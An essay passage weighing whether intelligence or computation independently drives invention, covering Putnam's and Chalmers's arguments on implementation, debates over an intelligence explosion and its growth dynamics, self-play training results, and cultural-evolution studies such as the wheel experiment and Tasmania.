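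A take-over is also not technological change. The researchers came closest to such change with a soup that ran on a simulation of a real microprocessor, the Z80. Better replicators repeatedly displaced earlier ones in that soup, but the improvement was in their ability to copy themselves.

### How a clock can "compute"

Calling computation a cause also assumes that computation is a fact about the machine. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system, even a rock, implements every finite-state automaton, which is a machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. John Searle argued that, under some interpretation, the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor. These arguments go further than the argument that intelligence causes nothing because observers ascribe it. If every physical system performs every computation,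 computation cannot explain why a computer helps to design an alloy and a rock does not.

Consider an automaton that reads a string of 0s and 1s and keeps track of whether it has seen an even or an odd number of 1s. A 1 makes it switch between its two states, Even and Odd, and a 0 leaves its state unchanged. Suppose it sits next to an ordinary clock and reads the digits 1, 0, 1, 1, one per minute.

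| Clock | Digit just read | State of the automaton |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | None | Even |
| 12:01 | 1 | Odd |
| 12:02 | 0 | Odd |
| 12:03 | 1 | Even |
| 12:04 | 1 | Odd |

We can now declare that 12:00 and 12:03 mean Even, and that 12:01, 12:02 and 12:04 mean Odd. Under this mapping, the clock goes through the right states and ends with the right answer, Odd, since three is an odd number. But we could write the mapping only because we had already worked out the states. The forum post *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* uses a list of whole numbers to argue similarly that such a mapping only lists the steps of the computation.

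### What a real implementation requires

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that a real implementation must support counterfactuals, meaning it would also have followed the automaton's rules if the input had been different. If the third digit had been 0, the automaton would have been in the state Odd at 12:03, but the clock would still have shown 12:03, which stands for Even. Of the 16 possible four-digit inputs, the clock goes through the right states for only one and gives the right final answer for eight, which is no better than guessing.

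This reply works for the clock because the automaton has an input. For automata without inputs, Chalmers found that Putnam was nearly right. Any object that contains a reliable clock and a dial (a part that stays in whatever position it starts in) implements all of them, and it satisfies the counterfactual conditions too. He concluded that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind.

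Adding inputs doesn't remove every false case. Imagine a device that has a dial, keeps a log of its inputs and prints 0 whatever number it receives, and a program that tests whether each number is prime but prints 0 either way. If we map each possible log to a state of the program, the device satisfies all the counterfactuals, though it never tests a number. Chalmers therefore also requires the separate parts of the automaton's state to correspond to separate parts of the device, which must affect one another as the rules prescribe. To fake an automaton with three parts, every part would have to record everything that had happened in all three, so the device would triple in size at each step and be about 5 × 10^47 times as large after 100 steps.

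Such a device is still logically possible, so Chalmers suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition. On the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's account, a physical system computes only if it is a mechanism whose function is to process its inputs according to a rule. A clock's function is to keep time, so relabelling its readings does not make it a counter of 1s.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, objects that over a limited period every open system still goes through the states of a given automaton's run. This is true of the clock, and it may be a problem for theories on which running the right program produces a mind. It doesn't affect causal claims, which are about what would have happened if something had been different.

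Chalmers accepts that one device can implement many automata, and that we choose which of them to mention according to our purposes. But whether the device implements a particular automaton is a fact about the device.

### What a program leaves open

Computation can therefore be a cause in the interventionist sense. If an engineer loads a different program onto the same computer, the computer will behave differently, regardless of who observes it. But Chalmers defines an implementation only by which states lead to which others, without specifying a speed, a source of energy or a material. He even counts marks on paper as an implementation if a person changes them according to the program's rules.

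Suppose a program needs 10^15 steps to choose the next alloy to test. A computer that carries out 10^12 steps a second would finish in about 17 minutes. A person working with pencil and paper at one step a second would need about 32 million years. Both would carry out the same computation and choose the same alloy, but only the computer could affect the rate of invention.

So even if computation causes faster invention, a forecaster can't tell from that alone which physical inputs the faster invention needs. The computer needs chips and electricity, and someone must still melt the metal and test it. Kurzweil's model combines all of this into a single figure for spending. In the soup, the researchers supplied the hardware and the power, and the replicators could spread only through the 131,072 strings they were given. Computing power is likewise one of several inputs to research, and the program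 that chooses the alloy does not determine which input will run short first.

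## Whether a closed system can keep raising its own intelligence

A program that rewrites itself might not need anyone to carry out its work, because both its material and its product are code, whereas a program that chooses alloys needs someone to melt the metal. If the self-rewriting program kept getting better at rewriting itself while nothing else changed, intelligence would meet the own-growth condition for an independent driver. Such a program would be a closed system, meaning one that improves itself without taking in new information from the outside world or acting on it. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how much a closed system could improve itself.

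### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers gives the most careful version of the argument for an intelligence explosion. He distinguishes three levels of intelligence: "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. People will create AI before long, unless a defeater prevents it.
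2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, unless a defeater prevents it.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, unless a defeater prevents it.
4. Therefore, AI++ will exist before too long, unless a defeater prevents it.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers supports the first premise by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, and that people should eventually be able to simulate a brain closely. For the second, he argues that developers will probably create AI by an "extendible" method, meaning one they can easily improve. Having children is not an extendible way to create intelligence, but programmers can nearly always improve a program or a learning algorithm.

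A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war, a ban on the research, and a machine that sees no benefit in building its successor. Chalmers thinks a lack of motivation is the most likely kind. He also counts shortages of resources as defeaters, though he admits in a footnote that one could instead say a system without the resources never had the ability. If a shortage of chips is only a defeater, the argument can be sound even if no machine ever gets far without more chips, so it doesn't establish the own-growth condition.

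### The proportionality thesis

The intelligence explosion comes from the third premise. If the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its creators, it is also a better designer than they were, so it can create a system 10% more intelligent than itself, which can do the same in turn. After 49 generations, the latest system would be more than 100 times as intelligent as the original designers (1.1^49 ≈ 107).

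This reasoning relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that any gain in intelligence brings a proportional gain in skill at designing intelligent systems. The thesis only needs to hold for one kind of system over the 49 generations. The argument also works without a general measure of intelligence. It can use any ability that improves itself in this way, such as programming, provided that gains in that ability bring gains in other important abilities. This condition matters a great deal for a forecast about invention, because a program could become much better at programming while remaining mediocre at metallurgy.

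Chalmers offers one piece of historical evidence for the thesis. He suggests that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance.

In his later reply to critics, Chalmers repeats a parody he heard from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. In the parody, a superteacher is someone whom we teach to surpass all existing teachers. Teaching teachers is one kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers doubts that a teacher who is 10% better can make her pupils 10% better at teaching, and he suspects that the limits of the brain would bring diminishing returns. He adds that a defender of the original argument can reply that designing AI is different. That is a reasonable defence, since a designer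 can change a machine's basic structure, while a teacher has to work with the brains her pupils already have. But Good's reasoning has the same form as the parody, so the case for an explosion has to rest on facts about machines.

### The growth equation

Even if each generation improves on the last, this does not tell us how fast intelligence would grow. A common way to model the pace is

dI/dt = c × I^k.

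Here I is intelligence, dI/dt is how fast it is growing, and c is a constant. The exponent k determines how strongly current intelligence affects further growth. Each time intelligence doubles, the yearly gain is multiplied by 2^k. The gain therefore stays the same if k is 0, doubles if k is 1 (exponential growth), and quadruples if k is 2.

The table shows three cases that all start at a level of 1 and initially grow at a rate of 10% a year.

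| | Level after 1 year | Time to reach 10 | Time to reach 100 | Time to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5 | 1.103 | 43 years | 180 years | 612 years |
| k = 1 | 1.105 | 23 years | 46 years | 69 years |
| k = 1.5 | 1.108 | 13.7 years | 18 years | 19.4 years |

When k is 1.5, intelligence passes every finite level before the end of year 20. The same happens for any k above 1, though the date varies. When k is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls, but intelligence keeps rising. The forecasts differ enormously, yet after one year the three levels are within 1% of one another, so nobody could tell from a short record of progress which forecast to expect.

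Two opposing effects determine k. More intelligent systems do more research, but the easiest improvements come first, so the remaining ones are harder to find. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes a model in which AI systems do all the research into making AI more efficient, using a fixed amount of hardware. In this model

k = 1 + λ − β,

where λ (lambda) measures how much additional researchers contribute and β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If doubling the researchers doubles their output, λ is 1. It is lower if they duplicate one another's work. The growth rate rises over time only if λ is greater than β.

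Suppose each doubling of efficiency doubles the useful research effort. If each doubling also makes the next 1% improvement 1.5 times as hard to find, the percentage growth rate rises by a third with every doubling, and k is about 1.42. If it makes the next improvement three times as hard to find, the growth rate falls by a third with every doubling, and k is about 0.42. Progress can therefore speed up even while ideas get steadily harder to find. Ord points out that this is strictly a model of an explosion in the amount of AI labour, since it describes systems that get cheaper to run, not more intelligent.

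### The length of a generation

The equation treats growth as continuous, but AI developers improve their systems in steps. If each of Chalmers's 49 generations took two years, all 49 would take 98 years. Chalmers also considers systems that double in speed with every generation. The first generation takes two years, the second takes one and the third takes six months, so infinitely many generations fit into four years. He grants that the laws of physics would eventually stop this. They would stop it early, because the 49th generation would have to design and build its successor in about 0.2 millionths of a second.

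Ord proves that if improvement comes in separate generations, intelligence can grow without limit by a fixed date only if the length of a generation shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If every generation takes at least a week, only finitely many can happen before any given date, and each can add only a finite amount. Growth could still be faster than exponential. Ord considers it highly unlikely that anyone could make generations arbitrarily short, and he doubts that researchers in the field expect literally infinite growth. They use equations that imply it to describe growth up to the point where something outside the model takes over.

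This result means a forecaster would need to know the minimum length of a generation as well as k. A value of k above 1 may correctly describe several years of extraordinary progress, but how far that progress goes depends on how quickly developers can train and test a new system.

The value of k also depends on the scale. Chess players' Elo ratings are the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, which compares players by their odds of beating each other. A rise of 400 points multiplies those odds by ten. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its progress is linear in Elo and exponential in odds, so k is 0 for Elo and 1 for odds. Switching between two such scales can change almost everything about the shape of the curve, but as Ord notes, it doesn't change whether growth becomes infinite by a certain date, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows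 without limit.

### Square roots, compilers and shrinking steps

Heylighen argued that an AI confined to a computer lacks the contact with the world that intelligence needs. He also thought that repeated self-improvement would level off, and compared it to pressing the square root key on a calculator again and again. Starting from 16, the display shows 4, 2, then about 1.41, 1.19 and 1.09, and gets ever closer to 1, which is a fixed point because it is its own square root.

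The comparison illustrates convergence but doesn't show that self-improvement converges. Heylighen chose the square root, an operation that brings numbers near 1 closer together. Multiplying by 1.1 is just as simple, and repeating it makes any positive number grow without limit. The two sides disagree about which of these operations self-improvement resembles.

Heylighen's other example, a compiler, is closer to the subject. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a computer can run, and a good one also makes the program faster. Since a compiler is itself a program, it can be applied to itself. Heylighen imagined that the first pass would make it 2 times as fast, the second a further 1.3 times, and the third a further 1.1 times. It would then be 2 × 1.3 × 1.1 = 2.86 times as fast as the original, and further passes would add little.

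The figures alone don't imply a limit. Gains of 2, 1.5, 1.33 and 1.25 times also shrink, but if the pattern continues, the totals are 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on without limit. A real compiler may stop improving even sooner than Heylighen's, because compiling it makes it run faster without adding any new ways to speed up programs. The example is a good reason not to treat speed as design ability, but it is weaker evidence about a system that can invent new methods, which is the kind Chalmers had in mind.

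In *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers*, McDermott (2012) raised a similar objection. If the increases in intelligence shrink exponentially from one generation to the next, intelligence approaches a limit, however many generations there are. Chalmers had already given an example in which a 10% increase leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Together, these increases would raise intelligence by only about 21%.

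Chalmers replied that his definitions require each system in the series to exceed the last by at least a fixed amount, δ (delta), so an endless series would pass any finite limit. This answers the charge that his argument is invalid, but it does not show that any real series of machines would improve by such steps. Chalmers accepts this and says that his argument may depend largely on the proportionality thesis. He was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it.

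McDermott also objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers answered that he needs an extendible method only to get from AI to AI+, and that more intelligent systems would keep finding new methods. He also argued that greater speed and numbers could have much the same effect as greater intelligence, even if human intelligence were near the limit. He imagined a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. But the Manhattan Project also had to build reactors and enrich uranium, which a faster mind could not do in a second.

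Ord observes that intelligence can also grow without limit even if each improvement is smaller than the last. If the first generation gains 10%, the second a half of 10%, the third a third of 10%, and so on, intelligence will eventually exceed any level, but doubling it would take about 620 generations. Proving that self-improvement has no limit would therefore do little to support the prediction of an intelligence explosion.

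### Closed worlds that stagnate

Heylighen also cited simulations of artificial life, in which programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. In the best-known simulations, new forms appear for a while and then stop appearing. He took this as evidence that open-ended growth needs an open system, one that keeps taking in new things from outside.

In one sense he must be right. A computer with fixed memory and no outside input must eventually stop or repeat itself, because it has a finite number of possible states. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, a number with more than 2,400 digits, so the existence of a limit doesn't show that it is near. Chalmers's argument doesn't require endless growth, only enough generations to far surpass human intelligence.

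The simulations' failure is evidence that closed systems stop improving, but it could also be because these particular worlds had little left to discover. They are small and simple, and the programs in them mostly compete to copy themselves. A richer closed world might take much longer to exhaust. To find out, we need to look at closed systems that have improved at something people value, and games provide the clearest cases.

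### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence, but disputes the assumption that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate through several factors of ten. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. A famous 1960 model extrapolated the accelerating growth of world population to predict an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

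Thorstad expects improvements in AI to get harder to find, as they have in other fields. The American drug regulator approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Computer chips kept improving at their usual pace between 1971 and 2014, but research productivity fell eighteenfold, and companies made up for it with far more staff and money. Thorstad adds that a single slow step can delay the whole process, and that chips are running into physical limits such as overheating.

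These examples show that β is well above zero, but not whether it exceeds λ, which the argument depends on. Chip research drew on a rapidly growing workforce from outside. A closed system would have to supply all the extra effort through its own improvement, so the chip record is a discouraging precedent unless AI labour multiplies very quickly. Thorstad recognises that many defenders of an intelligence explosion already include diminishing returns in their models, but replies that even a modest decline adds up over many generations.

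His argument from performance is weaker. He cites a survey that found exponential growth in computing power but only linear improvement in performance in several fields, including chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. He also notes that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, and doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. That doubt seems justified, and it is a reason not to treat computing power as a measure of intelligence. But the linear trend for chess and Go is in Elo ratings, and the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of winning. The trend therefore doesn't show diminishing returns unless someone explains why Elo is the right scale for design ability.

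Thorstad's criticism of the Turing example is stronger. The example comes from a single moment near the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. It also equates intelligence with design ability, though some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer. The machines Turing designed could not design anything, so the example doesn't cover even one full loop.

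Thorstad finds a similar weakness in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which expresses the rate of improvement as design effort divided by the difficulty of making further progress. Bostrom suggests that if developers simulated a human brain, they could soon simplify the simulation and run it faster. Thorstad agrees that early improvements might come quickly, but sees no reason to think they would continue long enough to produce a superintelligence. Bostrom himself accepts that returns might soon diminish.

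Some philosophers have defended weaker claims in response to such criticism. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but maintains that self-improvement could change AI systems in ways that matter for safety within a short time. *Rebooting the singularity* defends the hypothesis on both philosophical and empirical grounds, and defines it as a period of rapid technological progress after AI systems become able to contribute to AI research. That asks for much less than the sustained acceleration Thorstad attacks. It also doesn't require the system to be closed, so one could accept it and still deny that intelligence is an independent driver. (How much AI has sped up AI research so far is a separate, empirical matter.)

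### Learning by self-play

In self-play, a system learns by competing against itself. The most famous example is DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in 2017, which was given the rules of chess, shogi and Go but no human games. For each position, a neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning. A search procedure then used these suggestions to look several moves ahead and choose better moves than the network would have chosen alone. DeepMind trained the network to imitate those choices and predict the results of the games, so the next search started from better suggestions.

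AlphaZero, a nearly closed system, greatly raised its own skill at chess. It began by playing at random, and after four hours it was stronger than Stockfish, then one of the best chess programs. In nine hours it played about 44 million games against itself. It used thousands of specialised chips, but it did not need more of them to keep improving.

AlphaZero could improve without new information because the rules of chess already determine the result of every possible game. Nobody can see those results just by reading the rules, so a system that works some of them out becomes more skilful without learning anything from outside. Heylighen's claim is therefore too strong for problems whose rules are complete and known. But AlphaZero's rating rose steeply and then flattened, and no player can do better than perfect play. AlphaZero also never redesigned its own method of learning. Each version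 played chess better but was no better at building chess programs, so its success doesn't confirm the proportionality thesis.

Language models have since begun to set their own problems. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao and colleagues had a single model invent small programming puzzles and then attempt them. For example, the model might write a short program and an input, and later predict the output. Running the program gave the correct answer. The model was rewarded for correct solutions and for setting puzzles it could solve only some of the time, which kept them at a useful level of difficulty. A model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) improved by about 10 percentage points on average across coding and mathematics tests, although this stage of training used no problems written by people.

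The model was a closed system only during this stage, since it had already learned from a huge amount of human text and code. The gain was about 6 points for a smaller model and 13 for a larger one, which suggests that the benefit of self-play depends partly on what the model can already do.

Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to train a model without a program to check its answers. In their system, *R-Zero*, one copy of a model sets mathematical problems and another answers each of them several times. The most common answer counts as correct. The models improved at first, but as the problems got harder, the share of majority answers that were actually correct fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds, as judged by a stronger model. A majority vote can remove occasional slips but not a mistake that the model makes most of the time, and training on that mistake reinforces it.

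In a checkable domain, a system can test its ideas without the outside world because the results don't depend on what it already believes. An engineer gets such a result when a sample cracks. Running code, applying the rules of chess or checking each step of a proof with software can produce such results millions of times a day with little computation. But each result covers only what the checker tests. Proof-checking software can confirm that a theorem follows from certain axioms, but not that the axioms describe a metal or that the theorem was worth proving.

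Ord observes that much of the recent progress in AI has relied on rewards that a computer can verify, and that performance may level off on tasks without such rewards. He thinks current kinds of AI systems might not succeed at tasks whose results no algorithm can rate, even with unlimited computing power.

A closed system can check some results of AI research. It can test whether a change makes training faster by trying it, which requires only computers and time. It is harder to check whether the resulting model is more intelligent, because someone has to choose the tests. To check new alloys, a closed system would have to rely on a simulation, including any errors in its equations. A system trained against that simulation would tend to find alloys whose quality the simulation overestimates, and it would find more of them as it got better at searching.

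## Intelligence and accumulated culture in the history of invention

Human inventors start from tools and methods that other people have already tested in the world. This inheritance may explain why technology has changed so much over the past 30,000 years. People at the start of that period had brains about as large as ours, but no metal, writing or wheels. If individual intelligence has hardly changed since then, it can't explain the difference.

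Intelligence may have increased somewhat. Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, though psychologists disagree about how much of this was a gain in real ability. But farming, metalworking and the steam engine all came before this rise.

Jebari and Lundborg contrast human intelligence, which has changed little over historical time, with human techne (problem-solving with artefacts), which has improved considerably. A hiker with a satellite receiver can find her position to within a few metres, which Ptolemy could not do, but she need not be cleverer than he was.

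They add that techne varies more from person to person than intelligence does, and infer that machines would probably overtake human techne gradually. A wider range of ability does take a machine longer to cross, but whether the transition is gradual also depends on how fast the machine improves. Suppose the most capable person has 100 times the techne of the least capable. A machine would need almost seven years to get from the bottom of that range to the top if its techne doubled every year, but less than seven months if it doubled every month.

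History shows that technology can change enormously while individual intelligence stays about the same. But a factor that hardly changes can still be necessary, as oxygen is for a fire. Chimpanzees crack nuts with stones but have never built up anything like human technology, which suggests that something about human minds is necessary for it. We also can't tell from this history what would happen if intelligence rose.

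### The cognitive niche and the cultural niche

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in 2010 that humans evolved to fill a "cognitive niche". Plants and animals take many generations to evolve defences such as poisons and shells. People can reason about cause and effect, so they can invent a trap or a way of cooking within a lifetime, before the species they eat can adapt. Language and cooperation let them share what they have worked out.

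In 2011, the anthropologist Robert Boyd, with Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich, proposed a "cultural niche" instead. They argued that nobody is clever enough to work out everything needed to survive in even one habitat. In their view, people copy those who do well and keep the occasional improvement, which produces cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and technique that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent. *The elephant in the room* (Osiurak and Reynaud, 2020) quotes an example of theirs in which you notice that your uncle's bow shoots farther than yours. You copy its thickness, its taper and the way he attaches the sinew, although only the sinew makes a difference.

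Boyd and his colleagues also cite Arctic explorers. The 105 men who abandoned John Franklin's ships in the ice near King William Island in 1848 all died, in a region where Inuit had lived for centuries. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903 and learned from the local Inuit how to dress for the cold and drive dog sleds. Intelligence wasn't enough to save Franklin's men, but Amundsen's party had only seven men to feed, so what he learned may not explain the whole difference.

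Henrich's best-known example of a technique that its users could not explain is the preparation of bitter manioc, a root that releases cyanide. In the Colombian Amazon, Tukanoan women scrape and grate the roots, then wash the pulp to separate the fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid to make a drink, and leave the solids for two more days before baking them. Boiling the roots would be much quicker, and it would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate illness, but enough poison could remain to cause nerve damage after months or years. A cook who tried this shortcut would see no harm at first and would have good reason to drop the steps that protect her family, so she is safer copying her mother.

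*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* accepts that copying works while conditions stay the same, but argues that people often need to know why a technique works in order to adapt it. The later history of manioc supports this. Portuguese traders took the plant to Africa without the Amazonian method, and cyanide poisoning is still a problem in parts of the continent. Chemists who understood how the poison forms have since found that wetting manioc flour and spreading it out for a few hours lets the cyanide escape as a gas.

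### The wheel experiment

In 2019, Maxime Derex, Boyd and two colleagues published a test of the cultural niche carried out in Lille. They used a wheel that rolls down a one-metre sloping track. The wheel has four spokes, each carrying a weight that can sit in any of 12 positions. Two things determine how fast it rolls. Weights close to the axle make the wheel easier to spin, and an off-centre balance can give it a better start.

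The researchers arranged 70 students in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel faster, and everyone except the first in each chain saw the previous person's last two settings and the resulting speeds. Afterwards, each student predicted which wheel would win in each of ten pairs. The researchers paid students partly for their own results and partly for those of the next person in the chain.

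The wheels got faster. On their last attempt, students in the first generation averaged 123.6 metres an hour, so the wheel took about 29 seconds to reach the end. By the fifth generation, the average was 145.7 metres an hour, or about 25 seconds. Four handovers had closed roughly 70% of the gap between the first generation's average and the maximum of about 154. Scores on the prediction test did not improve; they were 4.60 out of 10 in the first generation and 4.47 in the fifth.

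In 14 more chains, students also wrote down a theory of the wheel for the next person. The wheels got faster at about the same rate as before. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both factors, while 32 received one about a single factor and 18 received something irrelevant. Students who read about one factor understood it better than students without a theory, but understood the other factor worse. They mostly built wheels that fitted the theory, so they had little chance to notice what it left out.

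The experiment shows that a device can improve without a measurable gain in understanding, but the measurement was too rough to rule out an increase of up to 0.25 points per generation, or a full point over the chain. The students also had some useful ideas from the start. Each chain had only 25 attempts, while four weights with 12 positions each allow 20,736 arrangements. The students tended to choose arrangements that helped the wheel to start, and the researchers accept that this sped up improvement. They did not compare chains of more and less able people, so the experiment doesn't show how much faster more intelligent students would have improved the wheels.

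### The case for technical reasoning

Osiurak and Reynaud reply that the experiment refutes only an "omniscient" kind of reasoning, which would reveal everything relevant about a device. They use "technical reasoning" to mean the ability to reason about the physical properties of objects, for example by transferring knowledge of cutting tomatoes with a knife to cutting wood with a saw. The knowledge behind it is hard to put into words and often wrong. Six-month-old babies expect an object to stay up if it touches its support at all, and only later consider how much of it rests there. A partly wrong belief can still help, so a student could build a better wheel yet do badly on the test.

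They therefore accept that nobody can work out everything they need to survive, but add that everyone can understand and improve each piece. They think learning from others speeds up the growth of technology, but reasoning makes that growth possible. They cite experiments in which chains of ten people built wire towers or paper aeroplanes. Learners' scores for technical reasoning were the best predictor of how well the chain did, whether people watched one another or talked. This is a correlation, however, and people who reason well about towers may also pay closer attention.

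Technical reasoning also differs from the general intelligence that forecasters usually have in mind. Osiurak and Reynaud link it to a small area of the left parietal lobe. Damage there causes difficulty with both familiar and unfamiliar tools, and they cite evidence that technical reasoning can function separately from the ability used for abstract logic puzzles. If they are right, a system could get much better at such puzzles without getting better at improving tools.

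Two other teams have repeated the wheel experiment. Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021), in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, found that understanding increased along with performance. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, tested 90 people in 18 chains in Gothenburg. Their wheels also got faster, and scores on the prediction test were unrelated to speed. But people's written theories, scored from 0 to 4, improved by about 0.4 points per generation over the first four generations, and better theories were associated with faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test was flawed, because people practised building wheels and then had to compare pictures of them.

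The better theories are not conclusive evidence of understanding either. Everyone after the first person in a chain read the previous theory before writing their own, so they could pass on a good sentence, just as they could a good setting, whether or not they understood it.

Högberg and colleagues also doubt that the experiment is good evidence about early technology. Participants chose settings on a computer while someone else moved the weights, and many did not at first notice the real wheel in front of them. A bow-maker, by contrast, learns by handling wood and sinew over many years. Participants also could not add a spoke or replace the wheel with something else, so the experiment tested how people adjust a device rather than how they invent one.

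*The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015) had already come closer to varying intelligence itself, in an experiment with both people and simple learning programs. It found that human reasoning played an important part in producing innovations, but that groups made more complex virtual artefacts than any isolated individual could make in the same time. These results fit neither a theory in which culture alone produces innovations nor one in which culture only passes on what clever individuals have invented.

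More recent work suggests that copying may involve reasoning. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* proposes that learners who receive incomplete information reconstruct the technique, and so converge on good solutions without copying every step. *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others make or teach* reports a brain-imaging study in which areas linked to technical reasoning were active while people watched others make tools or teach toolmaking. The study doesn't show that this activity is necessary for learning.

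### Tasmania and the size of a population

If technology depends on people learning from one another, the number of learners should matter. Henrich argued for this in 2004 with a model of Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia about 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the island had perhaps 4,000 people, and their toolkit was among the simplest ever recorded. Their ancestors had made bone tools, but these disappear from the archaeological record about 3,500 years ago.

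In the model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous one. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few people do better through luck or experiment. A larger population is more likely to include someone who does much better, and the next generation then copies that person. The average level of skill changes in each generation by

−α + β × (0.577 + ln N).

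Here α (alpha) is how far a typical copy falls short, β (beta) is how widely copies vary, N is the number of learners and ln is the natural logarithm. The table gives the change for β = 1 and two values of α.

| Learners | Change in skill per generation, α = 8 | Change in skill per generation, α = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 4,000 | +0.9 | +1.9 |
| 16,000 | +2.3 | +3.3 |

When α is 8, a population of fewer than about 1,700 loses skill over time, even if its members are as intelligent as those of a larger one. When α is 7, the threshold falls to about 620. Reducing α by one has the same effect as multiplying the population by 2.7. If abler people copy more accurately, as the theory of technical reasoning implies, then intelligence also matters in Henrich's model and can partly make up for a small population.

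In 2016, Krist Vaesen and three colleagues argued that population size does not explain such changes. Models like Henrich's assume that learners can find and copy the best expert in the whole population, but people in small societies learn many skills from their parents. Studies of hunter-gatherers had found that toolkits were more complex where getting food was riskier, and that population size made no clear difference. Tasmanians may therefore have given up some tools because they no longer needed them.

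Other evidence favours Henrich. Michelle Kline and Boyd compared ten societies in Oceania and found that the larger societies had more kinds of fishing tools, and that their tools were more complex. Henrich and several colleagues also replied to Vaesen's team that the theory concerns how many people exchange ideas, which may differ greatly from how many live in one place. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test, because archaeologists can rarely tell who learned from whom.

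Laboratory studies are easier to interpret. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of these studies, reports that culture is more likely to accumulate in larger or partially connected groups. Derex and Boyd likewise found that groups did best when they were large and only partially connected. Partial connection probably helps because people who can all see each other's work soon copy the same leader and stop exploring alternatives. These results show that group size and connections can affect technology, but not that they caused the losses in Tasmania.

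### The Global Brain

Heylighen, who denied that a confined AI could become superhumanly intelligent, believes that networks can. In his "Global Brain", people and computers play the part of neurons, and the links between them play the part of synapses. In the 1990s, he and Johan Bollen proposed a version of the World Wide Web that would learn from its readers, strengthening the links they used often and adding shortcuts between pages they read one after another. The network could then solve problems that no person or machine in it could solve alone. (The extended mind reaches into one person's notebook, whereas the Global Brain would include everybody's.)

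Suppose the ordinary alloy laboratory needs 50 trials for each alloy, and half of them repeat failures that other laboratories never published. If all the laboratories published their failures, it would need only 25 trials per alloy and could produce four alloys a year instead of two. Nobody on its staff would have become more intelligent, though an observer who treated all the laboratories as one system could say that the system had become more intelligent.

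More connection between people doesn't always help invention. In the wheel experiment, students who inherited a partial theory stopped exploring what it left out, and the best groups in Derex and Boyd's experiment were only partially connected. If everyone in a network quickly hears of the same promising alloy, they may miss a better one. Heylighen's comparison with the brain doesn't show that a network would have goals or choose its own research problems.

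This counts against explaining the history of invention by the intelligence of individuals, though it doesn't refute the claim that intelligence causes technological change. It also counts against the view that individuals meet the own-growth condition, since an inventor's ability comes largely from what others have worked out. If we attribute the ability to the group instead, it clearly affects the rate of invention and has grown for thousands of years, but it grew along with the group's population, tools and records. Counting all of these as part of the group's intelligence raises the same problem as Drexler's pool of AI models, because hardly any other inputs remain to hold fixed.

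AI systems could combine features of individuals and groups. A language model starts with much of what people have written down, and developers can copy it without any loss of skill. In Henrich's terms, α would be close to zero, so even a small population would not lose skills. But identical copies may make similar guesses, which would make β small. A million copies of one model might discover much less than a million people with different backgrounds.

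### Rival readings of the same history

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that forecasters disagree about AI mainly because they disagree about the history of technology. The paper uses "transformationalists" for those who expect AI to transform society and "sceptics" for those who doubt it, and divides each camp by how confident it is about the long term.

| Position | Claim about the future | Example |
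|---|---|---|
| Strong transformationalist | AI will inevitably transform society | Ray Kurzweil |
| Weak transformationalist | It probably will, if current trends continue and superintelligence is feasible | Nick Bostrom |
| Weak sceptic | Long-run trends are a guide to the future, but they level off | Theodore Modis |
| Strong sceptic | Nobody can make meaningful long-range forecasts of technology | Margaret Boden, a philosopher |

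Transformationalists tend to see the past as one accelerating process. An early example is the historian Henry Adams, who noticed in 1904 that coal production kept doubling. He derived a general law of acceleration from this, later extended it to human thought, and predicted that progress would become practically infinite by 2025. Sceptics are more likely to see separate developments that each ran into limits, and they point to the falling productivity of research.

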